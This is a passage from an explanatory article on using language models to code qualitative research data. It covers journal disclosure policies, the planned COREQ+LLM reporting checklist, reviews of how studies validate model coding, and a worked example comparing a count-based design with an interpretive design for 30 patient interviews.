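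Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that AI can prompt researchers to be reflexive without being reflexive itself. Goh cites a study of 371 transcripts of pupils' discussions in which a model counted a personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had dismissed the anecdote, and the disagreement made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells an AI tool for qualitative research, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

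The example is still a good one, but it worked because the analysts already had a view that the model's output could contradict. Goh also cites 96% agreement with experts in the same study. Agreement can mislead for rare codes, and one reader commented that it is the wrong measure for reflexive thematic analysis.

The debate has also reached management research. In October 2026, *Organization Science* published an editorial on the subject, *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI* (Murray, 2026).

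### Objections that better accuracy would not answer

Some objections would disappear if models made fewer mistakes, but others would remain.

| Objection | Would better accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|
| Models invent or alter quotations | Yes, and looking up the words in the transcript already does |
| Models apply codes wrongly | Largely, where a codebook defines the codes |
| Models misread groups they know little about | Only if accuracy improves for those groups too |
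| Codes are generic | Only in part, because a correct code can still be uninteresting |
| Companies may store or reuse confidential data | No |
| AI harms the environment and exploits workers | No |
| The researcher must make the meaning | No |
| Researchers have duties to participants | Only the duty not to misrepresent them |
| Researchers lose closeness to the data | No, and better accuracy could make it worse |

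Researchers' duties to participants go beyond accuracy. One researcher whom Schroeder and colleagues interviewed pointed out that participants "didn't agree to editing their words", a concern that accurate quotation would meet. Another feared that participants would lose trust if they learned that a language model had processed their data. Some interviewees worked with undocumented immigrants or political exiles and considered the risk to these participants too great, so for them the important question is whether they may share the data at all.

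People who tried ChatQDA, which runs a model locally so that transcripts stay on the researcher's computer, gave its security neutral ratings because they could not verify what the software did. One worried that an open model might contain malicious code. Researchers may need independent checks of the software as well as a promise that the data stay on their computer.

Goh argues that refusing AI can also fail participants, because much of what people say will go unread if only human analysts can read it. Analysing the 371 transcripts without AI would have occupied two research assistants for most of an academic year, by the study's estimate. This argument is serious for large collections that nobody would otherwise have the time or money to analyse, but much weaker for a study of 15 interviews, which a researcher can read in full.

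Even before language models, critics of coding software feared that it would put too much distance between researchers and their data. But that software mainly stored and retrieved passages that a person had chosen, whereas a language model can also choose and interpret the passages.

Closeness to the interviews also helps researchers catch errors. Someone who conducted and reread them can notice that a quotation sounds wrong, or that a theme leaves out something several people said. If models become more accurate, researchers will have less reason to read everything and will be less able to spot the errors that remain. Berdou (2026), writing for the agricultural research organisation CGIAR, argues that the effect of AI depends on whether people use the time it saves for deeper analysis or simply to produce more studies.

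In a small study, the researcher can preserve most of their closeness to the data by reading every transcript before using the model, though this takes up some of the time the model saves. Reading everything is impossible when there are millions of comments.

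## What checks and disclosures should a study report?

The checks and disclosures a study should report depend first on the journal. Journals that specialise in qualitative research disagree about whether authors may use a model for analysis, and those that allow it ask for less information than readers need to judge the coding. A reporting checklist for such studies was still being prepared in late November 2026.

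### Rules that bind authors

The journal *Qualitative Psychology* has the strictest policy, which it explained in a 2026 editorial, *A consideration of the ethics and methodological integrity of generative artificial intelligence*. The journal prohibits authors from using AI to collect or analyse data, interpret analyses or draft findings, and gives guidance on using it for translation. It therefore won't publish a study in which a model coded the interviews, however accurate the coding was.

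The Qualitative Report's *Policies* take nearly the opposite position. The journal welcomes AI for help with analysis, and its editors do not reject papers because of disclosed use. Authors must disclose the use both in the article and on the submission page, where they name the tool and explain how and why they used it. Editors may reject a paper at any stage if they discover undisclosed inappropriate use. This includes generating incorrect text, which would presumably cover an invented quotation. The American Journal of Qualitative Research's *Plagiarism and AI Policy* has the same rules in almost the same words.

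Neither of these two journals asks for prompts, error rates or a check of the quotations. A paper could meet their requirements with the sentence "The team used ChatGPT to code the interviews because it was faster." Some medical journals ask for more detail about the prompt. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine ear, nose and throat surgery journal PJOHNS, requires the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool and its version. *Disclosure is not documentation*, a 2026 article on such policies, concludes that many journals now agree on disclosure and human responsibility but that their rules remain uneven.

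### Proposals that do not yet bind anyone

The COREQ checklist dates from 2007 and has 32 items. Only one, on the software used to manage the data, applies to language models. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned extension called COREQ+LLM. An expert panel rates each proposed item, and the item enters the checklist if more than 75% of the panel call it desirable or essential. The team planned to publish the result in December 2025.

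That date has passed. In a 2026 conference abstract, *COREQ+LLM*, the team reports that 141 experts are taking part and lists the areas the checklist will cover, including the qualifications of the people operating the model, access and settings, prompts and how the researchers refined them, validation, bias and ethics. In late November 2026, the journal's list of works citing *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* included the team's review of earlier studies but no finished checklist.

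Braun and Clarke (2025), in *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research*, offer separate guidance for Big Q work, based on the values of that kind of research instead of a vote among experts. Baumann and colleagues make recommendations for studies that use a model's codes to test hypotheses.

| Source | Status in late 2026 | What it asks about a model's coding |
|---|---|---|
| *Qualitative Psychology* | Binding on its authors | Not to use it |
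| The Qualitative Report; American Journal of Qualitative Research | Binding on their authors | Tool, use and reason |
| PJOHNS | Binding on its authors | Full prompt, time, date, tool and version |
| COREQ (2007) | Binding where a journal requires it | Only the name of the software |
| COREQ+LLM | In preparation | Settings, prompts, validation, ethics and more |
| Braun and Clarke | Guidance for Big Q work | Reporting that fits the study's own approach |
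| Baumann and colleagues | Recommendation | Choices registered in advance; every configuration reported |

The same study can meet *The Qualitative Report*'s requirements and be ineligible for *Qualitative Psychology*, so a team should choose its journal before the analysis begins. Registering choices in advance works for a fixed codebook but not for reflexive analysis, in which the researcher's codes and questions are supposed to change.

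### What each item is for

The team behind COREQ+LLM reviewed 75 peer-reviewed studies, published up to May 2025, that had used a language model in qualitative research. Their counts, reported in *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026), show which details authors tend to leave out.

**Model, version and date.** *Navigating artificial intelligence in qualitative research*, a 2026 guide, recommends naming the tool, its version and the tasks it performed. Readers can then look up how well that model has done in other tests. Writing only "ChatGPT" is not enough, because that product has run on many models. Kempny and colleagues conclude that nearly all the studies in their overview specified the version, but the overview lists the tool in five of them only as "ChatGPT". The date helps because a company can update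 a model without renaming it.

**Prompts and settings.** Of the 75 studies, 46 printed at least part of a prompt, 19 described their prompts in general terms and 10 gave no details. Only 13 reported the temperature, which ranged from 0 to 1.31, and 56 reported no settings at all. A reader with the full prompt can check whether it included the codebook's exclusions. If it left them out, the codebook is not to blame for over-coding. Kempny and colleagues stress that these details let someone repeat the computation, but do not imply that another researcher should arrive at the same interpretation.

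**Studies should report every configuration they tried.** In 49 of the studies, researchers refined their prompts over several rounds, and one team raised its kappa from 0.47 to more than 0.79 this way. Refining a prompt is good practice, but the final figure overstates the model's performance if the team measured it on the same passages it used for refining. Readers therefore need to know how many models and prompts the team tried, and on which passages. This matters even more for studies that test hypotheses, because Baumann and colleagues could produce almost any result by choosing among configurations. They recommend registering the choices beforehand and reporting every combination tested.

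People who have seen a model's codes tend to repeat its mistakes, so a paper should say who coded the reference sample and whether they did it without seeing the model's codes. It should give the results for each code, and for each group if the study compares groups. For rare codes, raw numbers are more informative than percentages. If the model found 12 of 15 passages, a paper that reports only "80%" leaves out how small the sample was, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

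A paper that reports checking its quotations should say what the program compared, what counted as a match, how many quotations failed and what the researchers did with them. Saying only that the team "verified" the quotations could mean that they checked five at random or searched for every one. If software copied the quotations directly from the transcript, one sentence saying so is enough.

**Consent and data handling.** Readers need to know where the transcripts went, whether the company could keep them or train on them, and what participants had agreed to. *The ethics of using generative AI for qualitative data analysis*, an editorial in the *Information Systems Journal*, arose from an offer by the makers of ATLAS.ti to analyse researchers' data free of charge if they could use the data to train their own tool. Participants who consented to an interview study had probably not agreed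 to that. In Kempny and colleagues' review, 50 studies raised data privacy as a concern, and 34 of the reviewed studies did not specify whether they had used a website, a programming interface or a model on their own machines, so at least nine must have raised privacy without telling readers where the data went.

### How many studies check the model?

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as coders for social science or gave advice about using them. Of these, 85 recommended models for coding, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 (56%) disregarded validation. Only a few mentioned that coding errors could lead to false conclusions.

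The review covers papers about the method, not studies that simply use it, so the 56% is not the share of ordinary studies that skip validation. Only 16 of the 93 papers contained no test on real data, so at least 32 of the 48 must have tested models themselves. The 48 papers probably left out the advice that other researchers should check the model again on their own texts.

Kempny and colleagues seem to give a much more reassuring figure, that people verified the model's output in 97% of studies. The figure appears to come from a count of 73 studies that addressed the need for human oversight, which a study can do without checking any output. The count also cannot be quite right, since the same table lists four studies with no ethical discussion at all, which leaves at most 71. None of the review's categories covers whether anyone traced the quotations. The sampled studies probably also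 checked more than average, because 45 of the 75 aimed in part to compare the model with people, and researchers who want only the results have less reason to make that comparison.

The newest review, by Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues, covers 42 health studies published up to December 2025 and shows a similar gap. They report that authors consistently called human oversight essential, but only five of the studies looked at how well models extract quotations. Authors seem to agree that checks are needed much more often than they report the results of any.

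### Do checklists impose small q standards?

Many qualitative researchers distrusted checklists before language models arrived. Braun and Clarke argue that "one size fits all" tools suit the diversity of qualitative work poorly and can undermine the quality they are meant to protect. Cena et al. (2024), in *Quality criteria*, call agreement between coders an illogical and meaningless measure of coding quality where researchers treat knowledge as situated. They also report the criticism that well-known checklists, including CASP, are too prescriptive and make papers more alike. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues used CASP to rate all 42 studies in their review.

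Kempny and colleagues concede that checklists can encourage box-ticking, that COREQ covers only interviews and focus groups, and that nobody has updated it since 2007. They defend COREQ as a practical starting point because researchers and editors know it. They intend the extension to make the use of models transparent without prescribing a method.

The reply is convincing for items that describe what happened. A reflexive researcher who used a model can name it, print the prompt and say where the transcripts went without accepting any small q assumption. The reply is weaker for validation, because a reviewer who sees that a reflexive paper has left the validation row of a checklist blank may well ask for a kappa. The voting rule adds to the worry. An item passes with just over 75% support, so reflexive researchers cannot block one on their own if they make up less than a quarter of the panel.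 Fehring and colleagues do allow contested items to be recorded with the reasons for the dispute.

A simple solution is to let authors answer "not applicable" and explain why. Some teams have gone further and rewritten the list. For *Identifying and understanding the health-related quality of life outcomes*, a 2026 review of research with organ transplant recipients, the reviewers removed 19 of COREQ's 32 items and added four, which left 17. For example, they removed "Derivation of themes" and added "Approach to analysis". They used the shorter list to show where reporting varied, not to score the studies.

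Greenhalgh suggests focusing the debate on who has authority over the interpretation. Studies in both traditions could report this as a separate item, stating who decided what the passages meant and at what point the model's output entered that decision.

### One study of 30 interviews, planned twice

Suppose a team interviews 30 patients, 15 from each of two clinics, and each patient gives 50 answers long enough to code, which makes 1,500 passages. In the dataset that Martinez Montes and colleagues used, 15 interviews of 40 to 75 minutes filled 177 pages, so the team's transcripts would fill about 354 pages if the interviews were similar.

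In the first version, the team wants to report whether distrust is more common at one clinic than at the other. It could proceed like this:

1. Register the comparison, the codes, and the models and prompts to try.
2. Draw 300 random passages, 150 from each clinic, as the reference sample, and set them aside.
3. Draw another 100 passages. Two people code them, and the team uses them to clarify the codebook and choose the model and prompt.
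4. Two people code the reference sample blind with the final codebook, and a third settles their disagreements.
5. Run the model on all 1,500 passages, calculate its errors for each code and clinic, and correct the results.
6. Search the transcripts for every quotation, and read each one that will appear in the paper in its context.

Two people therefore read the same 400 passages, or 27% of the data. At two minutes a passage, that takes about 27 hours in total, compared with 50 hours for one person to code everything.

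The resulting paragraph in the paper might look like this:

> Model X (version of 1 October 2026) coded 1,500 passages from 3 to 5 November 2026 through the company's programming interface, at a temperature of 0. The team had compared two models and six prompts on 100 passages outside the reference sample; the appendix gives every prompt and its results. Two researchers coded the reference sample of 300 random passages without seeing the model's codes, and a third settled disagreements. The model found 40 of the 45 DISTRUST passages at clinic A and 27 of 45 at clinic B, and wrongly applied the code to 5 of the other 105 passages at each. A program found 550 of the model's 600 quotations word for word in the transcripts. A researcher restored the original wording of the other 50 or deleted them. The company did not keep the transcripts or train on them, and patients had consented to this processing.

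A reader can see at once that the model misses more distrust at clinic B.

Thirty patients are few for a comparison of counts, and no disclosure can fix that. If answers from the same patient have a correlation of 0.05 and the model makes errors at the rates above, the corrected gap between the clinics has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. The true gap would then have to be roughly 15 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Coding all 1,500 passages by hand would lower the standard error only to 4.4 points, and using the 300 hand-coded passages without the model would raise it to 6.5.

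The model therefore improves precision by about one point. That is a small gain for the extra work and reporting. Baumann and colleagues recommend relying on human codes alone where a false finding would do the most harm. A team with 300 interviews would have a better reason to use the model.

In the second version, the researcher wants to understand what distrust means to these patients and reports no counts. The researcher reads all 30 transcripts, codes them without a model and develops five themes. A model then searches one transcript at a time for passages that do not fit the themes. If it proposes 100 passages, the researcher reads every one in context and decides what it means.

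This version needs no reference sample, kappa or error rate, because the study makes no claim that such figures could test. It still needs the model's name, the prompts, the account of consent and a search for every quotation. Researchers should also report what the model changed, for example that 9 of the 100 passages led them to split a theme in two and the others changed nothing. Keeping the model's original output makes it possible to check this, and tools that save the prompt, passage and answer together, such as the one in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, keep that output automatically.

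| What people read | Counts by clinic | Interpretive study |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcripts | Not required for the counts | All 30, about 354 pages |
| Passages for choosing the prompt | 100, each by two people | None |
| Reference sample | 300, each by two people, blind | None |
| Passages proposed as exceptions to a theme | None | 100 |
| Quotations that fail the search, at the 8.3% rate found for GPT-4 | About 50 of 600 | About 8 of 100 |
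| Quotations printed in the paper | 15, in context | 30, in context |

At three minutes a page, reading the transcripts once takes about 18 hours, and reflexive analysis usually involves several readings. The model saves none of that time. It provides a second look at the data after the researcher has formed a view, and the researcher has to decide whether that is worth the risk to confidentiality. *The Qualitative Report* would consider either version if the authors disclosed using the model, but *Qualitative Psychology* would accept neither.
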